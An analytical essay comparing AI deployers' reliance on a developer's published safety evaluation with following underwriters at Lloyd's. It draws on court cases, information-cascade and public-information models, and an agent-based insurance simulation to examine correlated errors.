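# When many AI deployers rely on one developer's safety evaluation

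## How followers use a lead's judgement, in insurance and in AI

Companies that build large AI models (developers) test them for dangerous behaviour and publish the results. Many of the organisations that use these models (deployers) run no safety tests of their own and rely on the developer's published results. If the developer has made a mistake, it affects all of them. Insurers have worked with a similar arrangement for more than two centuries. At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where several insurers each take a percentage of one large risk, a lead underwriter assesses the risk and sets the price, and following underwriters take shares on the lead's terms. That history may offer evidence about what happens when many parties depend on one assessment, but how much of it applies to AI depends on how alike the two arrangements are.

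In December 1998 the insurance broker Aon was setting up the Energy '77 Cover, a facility for insuring oil and gas risks. Syndicate 535, one of the separately capitalised insuring units at Lloyd's, led the facility and signed for 50% on 22 December. By 7 January four followers had taken the rest, with 25% going to syndicate 62, 10% to Euclidian, 8.34% to syndicate 187 and 6.66% to syndicate 228. The High Court set out these shares in *Bonner & Ors v Cox Dedicated Corporate Member Ltd & Ors* (2004), a dispute over the syndicates' reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). All five had signed a standing offer. Whenever 535's underwriter or his deputy accepted a risk within the facility's terms, three of the followers were committed to their percentages. The judge called these three "true followers". The fourth, syndicate 62, had kept the right to see each risk and decide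 for itself.

One risk from the previous year's facility, which had a slightly different line-up, illustrates the judgement they were trusting. In April 1998 the deputy, Mr Seymour, agreed to insure a very deep oil well in Kern County, California. For a premium of $32,500, the syndicates would pay up to $20 million, above the first $5 million, towards bringing the well back under control after a blow-out. The well blew out in November, and they paid the full $20 million. While it was still burning, the broker asked for cover on a relief well. Seymour quoted $350,000 and settled at $275,000, but refused a request for additional liability insurance, writing "No thank you" beside it.

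Most placements concern a single risk. HMRC's *Lloyd's Manual*, the British tax authority's guide to the market, describes how a customer brings a risk to a broker, who discusses premium and conditions with an underwriter. The underwriter offers to take a percentage. If the customer agrees, the broker writes the details on a document called a slip, and each participating underwriter signs it for a share. The broker usually starts with a lead whose reputation will help sell the rest. The lead settles the price and wording, and followers add their percentages until the slip is full. Even an enormous risk can be placed quickly. According to Lloyd's *How the market works* (2019), the brokers Willis Faber opened the slip for the Titanic and her sister ship on 9 January 1912, placed over half the risk by that evening, and finished within three days, with some 12 companies and more than 50 syndicates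 taking part.

James Barnes, a broker, explained to a House of Commons committee in 1810 why so many people would sign so fast. *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* (Lloyd's Market Association, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that there were always men at Lloyd's who understood a given kind of risk, and that other underwriters would follow when they saw that someone whose judgement they trusted had begun a policy. *Marine Insurance in Britain and America, 1720-1844* (Kingston, 2005) quotes another witness to the committee, Angerstein, on how a broker used this. For an American voyage, he went to the part of the room where the Americans sat. A Baltic merchant would not begin the policy, "simply because he knows nothing about it", but once somebody who did know had begun it, others were often willing to sign at the same premium.

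In AI, followers can consult the system card, in which a developer reports a model's safety evaluation at release. It can run to well over a hundred pages. A typical card gives results from tests of whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, how often it refuses harmful requests, and how it behaves when it has tools and an opportunity to deceive. Some cards include findings from outside testers. The card also gives the developer's conclusion that the model is safe enough to release, with whatever safeguards the developer has added. Thousands of organisations then decide whether to use the model and for what, after reading the card, a summary of it, or neither. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to certain users, and must also evaluate models that pose systemic risk, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams,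 Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains.

### Facts, judgements and decisions

A follower can rely on the lead for facts, for a judgement about what the facts mean, or for the decision itself.

Lloyd's developed around shared information. Kingston describes runners collecting news along the docks, paid correspondents in foreign ports and, from the 1760s, surveyors who inspected ships for a common register. Two underwriters could read the same survey and still want different premiums. If the surveyor had missed rot in a hull, both started from the same wrong information, but each could still be suspicious for his own reasons. A deployer is in this position when it takes the test results from a system card and works out for itself what they imply for its product.

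A premium is a judgement, as is a developer's statement that the remaining risk is low. A follower that accepts the lead's premium no longer interprets the facts itself, though it still decides whether to join and how much of the risk to cover.

The true followers on the '77 Cover had also handed over the decision. Followers at Lloyd's can do this more formally through a consortium, a contract that authorises a lead to underwrite on their behalf. A deployer comes close to doing the same when it lets its product switch automatically to a developer's newest model on the day of release.

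Insurers have terms for part of this distinction. In the Lloyd's Market Association's glossary, a "silent" follower makes its own assessment before accepting the lead's terms, and a "blind" follower accepts them without one. "Blind" is an insult, and everyone the Association's consultants interviewed rejected handing over all risk assessment, although survey respondents were open to delegating much of the work.

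From outside, the two can be hard to tell apart. The Court of Appeal, in *ABN AMRO Bank N.V. v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance plc* (2021), dealt with a policy on stored commodities. In July 2015 the lead, Royal & Sun Alliance, agreed to an unusual clause that covered the bank if a client failed to buy back goods it had promised to buy. Nobody told the followers. At the 2016 renewal every one of them signed a wording that contained the clause, at least two without reading it, after the broker had described the policy to those two as unchanged. Two cocoa traders then defaulted, and the bank claimed some £31.3 million. The trial judge held the lead and eleven of the thirteen followers to the clause. According to RPC, in *It's Cocoa, Jim, but not as we know it* (2021), most of the underwriters had not read the policy, even though their internal rules required it. (RPC is the law firm that acted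 for the broker, so it had an interest in saying so, but it was reporting the judge's findings.)

Each follower had formally made its own decision, but few people had examined the clause. Some may have skipped the wording because they trusted the lead, and others because they trusted the broker or last year's policy. Similarly, a company that ticks "system card reviewed" on its purchasing form may not have examined the card, and a count of organisations that formally approve their own AI systems will overstate the number of separate judgements behind those approvals.

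### Where a developer is unlike a lead underwriter

The lead shares any loss with its followers. With the 1999 percentages, a $20 million claim would cost syndicate 535 $10 million and Euclidian $2 million before any reinsurance, so a careless lead bears the largest loss. Reinsurance weakens this protection, and all five syndicates had arranged it on the facility to pass on part of any loss. Leads of consortia also earn fees that, the Lloyd's Market Association notes, do not depend on claims. Still, the lead and followers are on the same side of the contract, so a price that is too low hurts all of them.

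Unlike a lead insurer, an AI developer sells the thing it evaluates, and a bad result may reduce its sales. Its system card is perhaps closer to a merchant's description of his own ship than to a lead's assessment of a risk. Kingston quotes a New York merchant, Gerard Beekman, who wrote to his London agents in 1749 to insure a slaving voyage. He praised the brigantine, the sailors and the captain, and hoped this would save him "one or two per Cent on the Premium". Underwriters had good reason to discount such letters. The law also came to protect them. In the '77 Cover litigation, all parties accepted that a broker seeking reinsurance had to disclose a known material loss before the contract was made. The documentation duty in the EU's AI Act is a step towards a similar duty of disclosure for AI developers.

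The comparison with Beekman is partly unfair to the developer. A developer deals with the same customers year after year, and outsiders can test its model once it is on sale, so an evaluation that turns out to be wrong can damage its reputation. Reputation mattered at Lloyd's, where, in Kingston's account, underwriters settled doubtful claims generously because they wanted the next piece of business. But the risk of losing reputation is a weaker incentive than having to bear half of the loss. Evidence from Lloyd's about honest mistakes by competent leads should therefore apply fairly well to developers, who can make honest mistakes too, but evidence that a lead's own money keeps its prices sound should not. If following a lead turns out to work well in insurance, that will give deployers only limited reason to think that relying on a developer's evaluation works well too.

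A slip may also reflect more independent judgement than its single price suggests. A broker who dislikes one lead's terms can try another. An underwriter who assesses a risk and quotes for it but fails to win the lead is called a "losing lead", and may then follow on the same slip. With a proprietary AI model, usually only the developer has full access before release, and no rival developer offers a competing assessment. Results from insurance may therefore reflect a mixture of judgements, whereas AI has something closer to one.

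Every insurer on the slip for the Californian well covered that same well, and each bore a fixed share of the loss from the blow-out. Deployers, by contrast, put one model to many uses. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the combined text a crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and a passing moment of stress ends up as a formal workplace report. An evaluation of the language model alone would not have covered the chain of components that produced the report, and each party typically sees only the components it controls.

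Models borrowed from insurance can mislead in two ways here. Followers on a slip suffer together, but deployers who share an evaluation will not necessarily do so, because a flaw the developer missed may be harmless in a tool that drafts advertisements and serious in one that can send payments. Insurance models would overstate the damage in such cases. They also leave out a kind of error that has no good equivalent in insurance. An evaluation of a model can be correct and still be the wrong guide to a particular deployer's system, whereas a correct assessment of an oil well is correct for every follower. Only tests of deployed AI can reveal how common this error is.

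Insurance followers can also control their exposure very precisely. Individual shares of the Titanic risk ran from £200 to £75,000, so an underwriter who doubted that the ship was "unsinkable" could take a small share. A deployer with doubts about a model can restrict it to minor tasks or withhold permissions, but this is less precise and works only if the deployer has correctly guessed where the danger lies.

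Finally, insurers measure their results in money. At $32,500 for $20 million of cover, the premium on the Californian well would break even, ignoring expenses and smaller claims, if about one in 615 such policies led to a full claim. One blow-out does not prove that the price was wrong, but a few thousand such policies would come close to settling the question, because premiums and claims are both sums of money recorded in the same accounts. AI deployers have no comparable accounts. The harms that Williams and colleagues list include intimate images made without consent, cyberattacks and help for terrorists seeking biological weapons, and most of the victims would have no contract with either the developer or the deployer.

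Insurers pay for harm to outsiders (the arrangement that brought the Californian well to Lloyd's had a section for liabilities to third parties), but only once someone has established how much the policyholder owes for it. Where the law makes deployers liable, they have a reason to check that is similar to a following underwriter's. Elsewhere they have less reason, and the care that underwriters take with their own capital is more likely the most to expect from deployers than the average. AI will often have no equivalent of the loss records that might expose a bad lead at Lloyd's.

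### Why it can be sensible to defer

Deference can still make sense, because if a thousand deployers each repeat the developer's tests, they pay for them a thousand times and mostly learn the same thing. The Lloyd's Market Association describes similar duplication in insurance, where the lead and followers each check the same outside firms to which they have delegated underwriting. It is working on a service that would collect the information once, through a fixed set of questions, and leave any insurer free to ask more. Removing this duplication could lower insurers' costs and, in the end, their clients' premiums. The service would share facts, but each insurer would still have to decide what they mean.

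Skill is a reason to defer, as well as cost. Angerstein's Baltic merchant would not have improved an American policy by insisting on his own premium, and a small firm with no safety staff may do worse by second-guessing a system card than by believing it. Deference also lets more people take part. When promoters sought charters for insurance corporations in 1717, one attraction was that people with money but no knowledge of shipping could back marine risks and leave the underwriting to experts. A school or small business that buys in an AI model benefits in a similar way.

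The developer can also examine what others cannot, including the model's internal parameters, its training data, and versions that have no safeguards yet. Neumann and Singh point out that a customer who buys access as an online service sends inputs and gets outputs back without necessarily seeing any of the model's workings. Williams and colleagues find that even firms that fine-tune or otherwise modify a model may be unable to identify the risks their own changes create if they lack enough access or information. Their article doesn't cover firms that use a model unmodified, but those firms seem unlikely to be better equipped.

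The argument from access is strong for questions about the model itself, such as whether it can explain how to culture a dangerous virus. It gets weaker the more a question depends on how the model is used. Williams and colleagues think developers are unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification. Developers also know little about a given deployer's customers, records or connected software. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model will misread its discharge notes can test the model on those notes, which the developer usually doesn't have.

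## Theory: why following pays, and when it makes errors spread

Suppose fifty hospitals use the same model to summarise discharge notes, and all of them were wrong to trust it. They might all have read the same system card, which contained a mistake. This would be a common-source error. Or two hospitals might have tried the model on a few notes and liked it, a third might have adopted it because those two had, and the other forty-seven might have followed. This would be an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and disregard their own information.

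The two are easy to confuse because they have the same outcome, but they need different remedies. In a cascade, many of the later hospitals may have run small trials that went badly and then ignored the results. Sharing those results could have prevented the mistake. If the hospitals had only the system card, sharing what they knew would not have helped, and someone would have had to gather new evidence.

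### One assessment with many users

Sharing an evaluation need not change any single deployer's risk. Say that each of n deployers has a probability p of suffering harm from a flaw that its evaluation missed. The expected number of victims is np, whether the deployers rely on one evaluation or on fifty equally good ones. Sharing changes the spread around that average. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances, here p(1−p) each, plus a covariance for every ordered pair, of which there are n(n−1). If ρ is the correlation between any two deployers' outcomes, each covariance is ρp(1−p), and the variance of the number harmed is

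n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]

With 50 deployers and p = 0.1, five suffer harm on average, whatever the correlation ρ. If ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about 2, and the chance that ten or more suffer harm is roughly one in forty. If ρ = 1, the standard deviation is 15, with a 90% chance that no deployer suffers harm and a 10% chance that all 50 do. Even ρ = 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 5.

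This ρ measures how far the deployers' harms coincide, not how far their judgements do. Fifty deployers who trust the same system card share all its errors, but they use the model differently, so an error may harm only some of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer missed a flaw, and that such a flaw would harm each deployer with a probability of one half, independently of the others. Each deployer's risk is still 10%, but ρ is 0.44 and the standard deviation of the number harmed is about 10. There is an 80% chance that no deployer is harmed and a 20% chance that the flaw exists, in which case it harms about 25 of them.

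Whether that is worse than a steady five victims depends on how much harm the failures do. Someone who only adds up harm over many years should be indifferent. Clustering is worse if the fiftieth failure does more damage than the first, for instance when a hospital can't send patients to a neighbouring one because both have the same problem. It can also be better, since people are more likely to notice fifty failures with one cause, and the developer can correct them all together. An individual deployer's own risk is 10% at every value of ρ, so it has little reason to spend much on making its failures less like everyone else's.

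The same arithmetic tells us how much a group of assessors knows. Suppose n of them estimate a risk and somebody averages their answers. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ (this time the correlation between judgements), the average has a variance of σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ]/n. An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgements:

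n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

For 50 assessors with ρ = 0.5, this is 1.96. Five such assessors give 1.67, so the other 45 together add less than a third of a judgement. However many assessors join, the number can't rise above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the number for 50 assessors from about 2 to 4.6. The formula is exact for averages of equally good numerical estimates, and a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts or assessors of unequal skill.

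Enlarging a group can even make its decisions worse. GovExec (2017) quotes Kao, who studies decisions in animal groups and found that a group that gets too large relies too much on highly correlated information. This could happen if, for example, each member has a 60% chance of following a cue that everybody can see, and otherwise follows a better cue of its own. In a group of five, members using their own cues will sometimes be the majority. In a group of five hundred they almost never will be, so the group's decisions will be only as good as the shared cue.

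### Copying earlier adopters

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the standard account of how a cascade forms among people who reason rationally. To apply it to AI, suppose a model is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable for some job. Deployers decide one at a time whether to adopt it. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier deployers chose but not their test results. A deployer only wants to be right, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

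The first deployer follows its own test result. The second can infer that result from the first deployer's choice. If its own test agrees, the second makes the same choice. If the tests disagree, the two results cancel out and it decides by coin toss.

Suppose the third deployer sees that the first two have adopted the model. The first must have had a favourable test result. The second probably did too, but it may have had an unfavourable one and tossed a coin. The probability of two adoptions in a row is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if the model is suitable and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if it is unsuitable. Seeing both adopt therefore raises the chance that the model is suitable from 50% to 75%. An unfavourable result from the third deployer's own test lowers the chance to 57%, which is still above 50%, so it adopts whatever its test found.

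The fourth deployer knows this, so it learns nothing from the third one's choice. It is in the same position as the third, and it adopts too. The thousandth deployer sees 999 adoptions but has no better evidence than the third did.

Two early rejections start a cascade in the same way. If the model is suitable, the first two deployers both adopt it with probability 0.595 and both reject it with probability 0.195. If they split, the third deployer is in the same position as the first. The chance that the deployers eventually settle on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. The chance that no cascade has started after ten deployers have decided is about 0.04%.

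Following still helps in this model. A deployer that relies on its own test is right 70% of the time, and one that joins the cascade is right 75% of the time, however long the queue gets. That gain is small given how much information the deployers have between them. If three deployers shared their test results and went with the majority, they would be right 78% of the time, and fifty would be right more than 99.8% of the time.

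The 25% figure depends partly on the assumption that people flip a coin when the evidence is balanced. In a later survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume that people follow their own signal instead. The second person's choice then reveals more about their signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 16%. That is still nearly a hundred times the error rate from pooling fifty tests.

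*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example. A hundred people are choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, and the general view favours A by 51% to 49%. Each person has also had a private tip, all of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels that one out, so she follows the general view and also goes to A. Everybody else does the same, although the hundred tips together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality". The second person's choice was sensible for her, but it kept the other 98 from learning what she knew.

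Both models depend on choices being crude. If people can choose how much to commit as well as whether to commit, a small difference in belief produces a small difference in action, from which later people can infer the belief. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, describe this as one of two apparently devastating objections to herd models, since herds vanish from the basic version once investors can vary the size of their investment. They argue that the objection isn't devastating if one also drops the assumption that investors move in a fixed order. The objection has some force at Lloyd's, where a doubtful underwriter can sign for a small percentage and the next one can see it on the slip. Outsiders usually learn only that a deployer uses a certain AI model, which is much closer to a yes or a no.

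#### When the first to decide knows more

In the model above everyone is equally well informed, whereas a lead underwriter or a developer should know more than those who follow. This helps if the advantage is large, but a small advantage can hurt. Suppose the first deployer's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If the second deployer's test disagrees with the first deployer's choice, the second deployer should now defer instead of tossing a coin, and so should everyone after it. The whole queue is then right 71% of the time, whereas a queue of equally well-informed deployers would have been right 75% of the time.

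A published evaluation has the same effect, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in the survey. If it is even slightly more reliable than a private test and comes out before anyone has decided, no private result influences a choice. When private tests are right 70% of the time, a public evaluation leaves later deployers worse off if it is right between 70% and 75% of the time, and better off if it is more accurate than that. This harmful range is narrow, but it assumes that deployers would otherwise copy one another in turn. If they would instead pool their own results, the public evaluation would have to be very accurate to leave them better off.

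#### Why cascades break

A cascade may contain thousands of adopters, but it rests on the evidence of the first few, and everyone in the theoretical model knows this. Suppose an outside laboratory publishes one unfavourable test of an AI model that a long line of deployers has adopted. The next deployer had been 75% confident in the AI model. If the laboratory's test is as reliable as the deployer's own, that confidence falls to 57%. An unfavourable result from the deployer's own test would now lower it to 36%, so the deployer has a reason to look at that test again. The laboratory's test needs to be right only a little more than 57% of the time to have this effect.

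Occasional public information can therefore make the correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the outcome of a thousand decisions when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public information, the queue ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten, even though each public signal is no more accurate than a private one. They cite a possible real case in which 84 growers in a New Mexico village were offered a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1947, two years after its introduction, 60% had adopted it. Two years later, only 3% were still growing it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

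Real crowds may change course less easily than this, because people may not realise how little evidence the crowd's choice rests on. The survey discusses "correlation neglect", the mistake of treating several people's choices as separate pieces of evidence when they come from one source. Someone who counts a thousand adopters as a thousand favourable tests will not change course over one bad result. Economists have run the game in laboratories many times, and such experiments can test whether people make this mistake.

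Deployers who rely on a common source also respond differently to new information. If the system card rests on thousands of careful tests, they are right to keep relying on it when one small outside test contradicts it. But a correction from the developer can change all of their assessments in a day.

### Why few deployers pay to check

Tests cost money, which the argument so far has ignored, and a deployer that can see what others do has less reason to pay for one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would cost each of fifty deployers £100,000, and a £20,000 test has an 80% chance of finding it. The test is worth £4,000 to a single deployer (5% × 80% × £100,000), so none would buy it alone, even though it is worth £200,000 to all fifty together.

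Making the test cheaper only partly solves this. At £3,000, any deployer would run it if nobody else was going to. But once one deployer has tested the model and published the result, a second independent test is worth only about £800 to anyone. So each would rather wait for another to go first, and they may all wait a long time.

Grossman and Stiglitz made the classic version of this argument about financial markets in 1980. If prices reflected everything informed traders knew, nobody could profit by paying for information, and prices would then have no information to reflect. Someone therefore has to be able to earn a return on gathering information. A lead underwriter can earn one through its larger share of a well-priced risk and, in a consortium, through fees from the followers. A deployer that tests a model carefully and publishes the result pays for all the testing but gets only the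 same benefit as its competitors.

A decision-maker may also copy others to protect his career. Scharfstein and Stein modelled this in 1990, and Banerjee explains how their account differs from his own. In their model, managers gain by convincing an employer that they are right. Some have useful information and others have useless information, but a manager can't tell which kind he has. Since useful information tends to point the same way, a manager who agrees with his predecessor looks more likely to have it. Copying can therefore be safer for him than following his own view. This can happen with only two people, whereas in Banerjee's model two people on their own do as well as they can.

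A risk officer who approves a model that every competitor has approved will have made the same mistake as everyone else if it fails, but if she rejects it and it turns out to be fine, she will have to explain herself alone. Evidence that would break an ordinary cascade may not change her decision, because she may privately believe it and still prefer to be wrong with everyone else. Better system cards would do little about this. It would help if her employer judged her on how she reached the decision.

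### How much weight a public report gets

Deployers who do test a model must still decide how far to trust their own result when it differs from the published one. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) studies people who each have a private signal about an unknown quantity and also see a public signal. Each person loses by acting on an estimate far from the truth, and also by being further than average from what everyone else does. The second loss has weight r, between 0 and 1. A deployer might care about staying close to others because a court or regulator will compare its precautions with common practice.

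Let α be the precision of the public signal (one divided by its error variance) and β the precision of each private signal. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α+β). In equilibrium, people give it

α / [α + β(1−r)]

which is more. A private signal helps you to guess the truth. The public signal helps you to guess both the truth and what other people will do, since they have all seen it as well. With equally precise signals and r = 0.75, it gets a weight of 80%, when accuracy alone would justify 50%. Any error in it then has more influence than it deserves.

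Publishing a poor report can therefore leave people further from the truth than publishing none. The table shows an example with r = 0.75 and the precision of private signals set to 1. Errors are expected squared distances from the truth.

| Precision of public report | Weight people give it | Resulting error | Error if they cared only about the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
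| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Many readers took this as an argument for secrecy, particularly by central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the model mostly supports the opposite conclusion. A slightly more precise public report can do harm only if α/β is below (2r−1)(1−r). That expression reaches its maximum of one eighth at r = 0.75, the value used in the table, so extra precision does harm over the widest range of α/β there. If the public report is at least as precise as a private signal, people do better with it than without it for every value of r. Central banks spend far more on forecasting than any private firm, and Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that their information was eight times as noisy as a private firm's.

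Morris, Shin and Tong accepted this in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*. They added that the choice is often whether to publish at all, and that publishing then helps only if the report's precision exceeds β(2r−1). When people care a great deal about matching each other, this threshold is nearly as high as the precision of their own information.

For AI, the exchange favours publishing system cards, since a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are surely more precise than a typical deployer's. But a developer's tests could easily be less than an eighth as precise about how an AI model handles one hospital's notes as a trial on those notes. The theoretical result that publishing can do harm applies there, but only to deployers who have run such a trial and who care more about matching others than about being right (r above one half).

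The reply also has an example that matters more for shared evaluations. Private and public errors have been independent so far, but here Morris and colleagues let some noise enter both, as it would if a strong but mistaken conventional wisdom had taken hold. The authority can publish its best estimate, which contains some of the shared noise, or a cruder estimate free of it. In the middle of the range they plot, with r = 0.5, the best estimate has an error variance of 0.5 and the cruder one has 1. Yet people's average squared error is 0.39 if they see the best estimate and 0.35 if they see the cruder one, because the cruder one's errors don't overlap with those in their private information.

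Svensson replied that the authority's estimate would probably contain less of the shared noise than this, for instance if the authority had averaged many private signals, and that publishing its best estimate would then help. Under his assumption the error falls to 0.20. The result therefore depends on how much of a public assessor's error is shared by its readers. A deployer that checks a system card by running the same public benchmarks as the developer gets a private signal with much the same noise. It might learn more from a rougher test of another kind.

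*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) extends the model to a wider class of situations and finds that people who gain from matching each other react more strongly to public information, which makes the overall outcome more volatile. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) argues that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger if the authority can also act on what it knows, as a central bank can. A developer can likewise fix a flaw as well as report it. But it may not want to, so readers of a system card have more reason than a central bank's audience to insist on seeing the evidence.

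All these results measure how far individuals are from the truth. The best weights are different if what matters is their average judgement, for example because a regulator judges how safe a model is from how cautiously deployers in general treat it. Averaging tends to cancel private errors but leaves the public error in place. Morris and Shin give the formula for the best weights in this case. For 50 deployers with private signals as precise as the public one, the public signal should get a weight of 1/51, or about 2%. Deployers who each try to be as accurate as possible would give it 50%, and their average would have a squared error 13 times as large as necessary. Most of what the deployers collectively know is therefore wasted, even though each acts sensibly and none needs to want to conform.

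### Making some people decide alone

If copying destroys information, a group may gain by stopping some members from copying. Banerjee showed that a large enough population can do better if the first few people can't see each other's choices. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, later examined what happens when a planner makes some people, called "guinea pigs", decide early.

If fifty deployers each rely on their own 70% test, 35 of them will be right on average. If they decide one after another and copy sensibly, the average rises to between 37 and 38. If nine decide alone and reveal their choices, and the other 41 follow the majority, it rises to about 43, because a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

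The nine do slightly worse than they would as late members of the queue, since they are right 70% of the time instead of 75%. The other 41 gain 15 percentage points. If deployers had to agree on the rules before knowing their group, all of them should accept this arrangement, since each would expect to be right 86% of the time. Once they know, the nine would rather wait and watch. That is why Sgroi needs a planner, and why Banerjee also considers incentives that heavily penalize anyone who follows others to a wrong answer and equally reward everyone who finds the right one.

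Changing the order in which people decide can also help. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, so that the juniors would commit themselves before hearing from the most respected member. A broker filling a Lloyd's slip does the opposite, going first to the underwriter whose name will persuade the rest. This helps fill the slip, but it makes it harder to find out what the other underwriters think.

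Isolation only helps if the nine have different evidence. If they all run the same benchmark and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their nine judgements carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The other 41 would then learn little from them, even though the nine decided separately.

### When deferring is the better choice

A deployer's own test is worth paying for only if the result could change what the deployer does. Suppose a model passes a published evaluation that is right 95% of the time, for suitable and unsuitable models alike, but fails the deployer's own test, which is right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent and the model was equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable beforehand, it is still 89% likely to be suitable. A deployer that considers adopting an unsuitable model as bad as rejecting a suitable one should therefore adopt the model whatever the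 result of its own test, so the test would have no value to it even if it were free.

That changes if one mistake is much worse than the other. An unfavourable test leaves an 11% chance that the model is unsuitable, which is enough reason to reject it if adopting an unsuitable model would be more than about eight times as bad as missing out on a suitable one. So a firm that uses a model to draft advertisements can reasonably defer to an evaluation that a hospital should check, even if the evaluation is equally accurate for both.

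The evaluation's 95% accuracy also has to hold for the deployer's own question. A general evaluation may be little better than a guess about how a model handles one hospital's records. In that case, the hospital's own test should take precedence, even if it is only 70% accurate.

A developer's interest in selling the model is also a reason to defer less, mainly when the developer approves the model. Suppose a developer approves 95% of suitable models but also half of the unsuitable ones. Its approval then makes a model only 66% likely to be suitable, and one unfavourable result from a test that is right 70% of the time lowers that to 45%, so the deployer should test. If the same developer says the model is *not* suitable, the deployer has little reason to check, because the developer would rarely reject a suitable model.

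Deferring is less risky when the decision is easy to reverse. A deployer that hears about other people's problems with a model, and can drop it within a day, can follow other deployers at first and change course if problems are reported. One that has rebuilt its records system around the model will hear the same news but be unable to act on it for months, so it has more reason to run its own test before adopting the model.

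## Simulations of insurance markets that share one judgement or one risk model

The models in the last section are simple enough to solve on paper, because each person makes one decision and then leaves. Insurers make thousands of decisions, and the results of earlier ones affect later ones. A firm that loses heavily this year has less capital next year, so it insures less, and the customers it drops go elsewhere or get no cover. Researchers study such chains of effects with agent-based simulations, which are computer programs in which many decision-makers ("agents") each follow simple rules, month after month. The behaviour of the market as a whole results from the agents' dealings with one another and is not itself programmed. The researcher can then change one rule, run the program again and compare the results.

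In 1693 French privateers attacked an Anglo-Dutch convoy of about 400 merchant ships, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt. Much of the industry had insured the convoy and underestimated the same dangers, including a naval escort that was too weak. Nobody can rerun the attack with underwriters who disagreed about the escort to see whether fewer would have failed. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) recount the disaster in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, then simulate a market in which they could run the equivalent experiment.

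### One risk model or four

The simulated world has 20,000 properties of equal value, spread over four regions. Occasionally a catastrophe hits a region and damages every property in it, destroying between 25% and 100% of the region's total value, and about 40% on average. Each insurer uses a risk model to estimate the loss that only one catastrophe in 200 would exceed, and accepts a new customer only if its capital is at least twice that amount. It also tries to keep its estimated risk about equal across the four regions. Insurers can buy excess-of-loss reinsurance, which pays the part of a loss above an agreed amount, from reinsurers that use the same risk models. Firms that run out of money fail, and new ones enter at random.

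Each risk model in the simulation underestimates the danger in one region by a factor of two and overestimates it in the other three by the same factor. If the whole industry uses one model, every firm underestimates the danger in the same region. If it uses four, a different quarter of the firms underestimates the danger in each region. Heinrich and colleagues ran the simulation 400 times for each number of models, with 4,000 simulated months per run. The models are equally accurate and each set of runs used the same 400 sequences of catastrophes, so any difference in the results comes from the number of models in use.

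The table counts the events, over all 400 runs, in which more than 10% of firms failed.

| Risk models in use | Standard version | No reinsurance | Half the safety margin | Half the margin, no reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

The counts are the same in the 2019 preprint and in the 2021 journal version of *A simulation of the insurance industry*. (The text of both versions says that roughly 4,200 "firms" failed with one model, but the number refers to events, each of which involved many firms.)

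Using four risk models instead of one cut these large failures by 63%, though the total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed. With one model, events of every size up to about 35% of the industry occurred, while with four only a few exceeded 27%. In a summary for Oxford's mathematics department, Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco say that any risk model will sometimes fail, but that the serious danger is that all firms will make their mistakes together.

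Using four models also reduced the number of uninsured properties from about 6,000 to about 3,000 and raised the average number of insurers from 54 to about 66. The effects were larger without reinsurance, with uninsured properties falling from about 8,000 to 2,000 and insurers rising from about 70 to 120. Premiums barely changed in either case.

Heinrich and colleagues attribute the gain in coverage to the difficulty of balancing a portfolio when everyone has the same model. A firm whose model puts the danger at half its true level in region A and twice its true level elsewhere would need four times as many customers in A as in each other region to equalise its estimated risk across regions. If every firm wants that mix, they compete for the customers in A and turn others away, whereas most customers find an insurer when different firms favour different regions. AI deployers don't compete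 for customers in this way, so they should not expect the same benefit from several evaluations. The reduction in simultaneous failures is more relevant to them.

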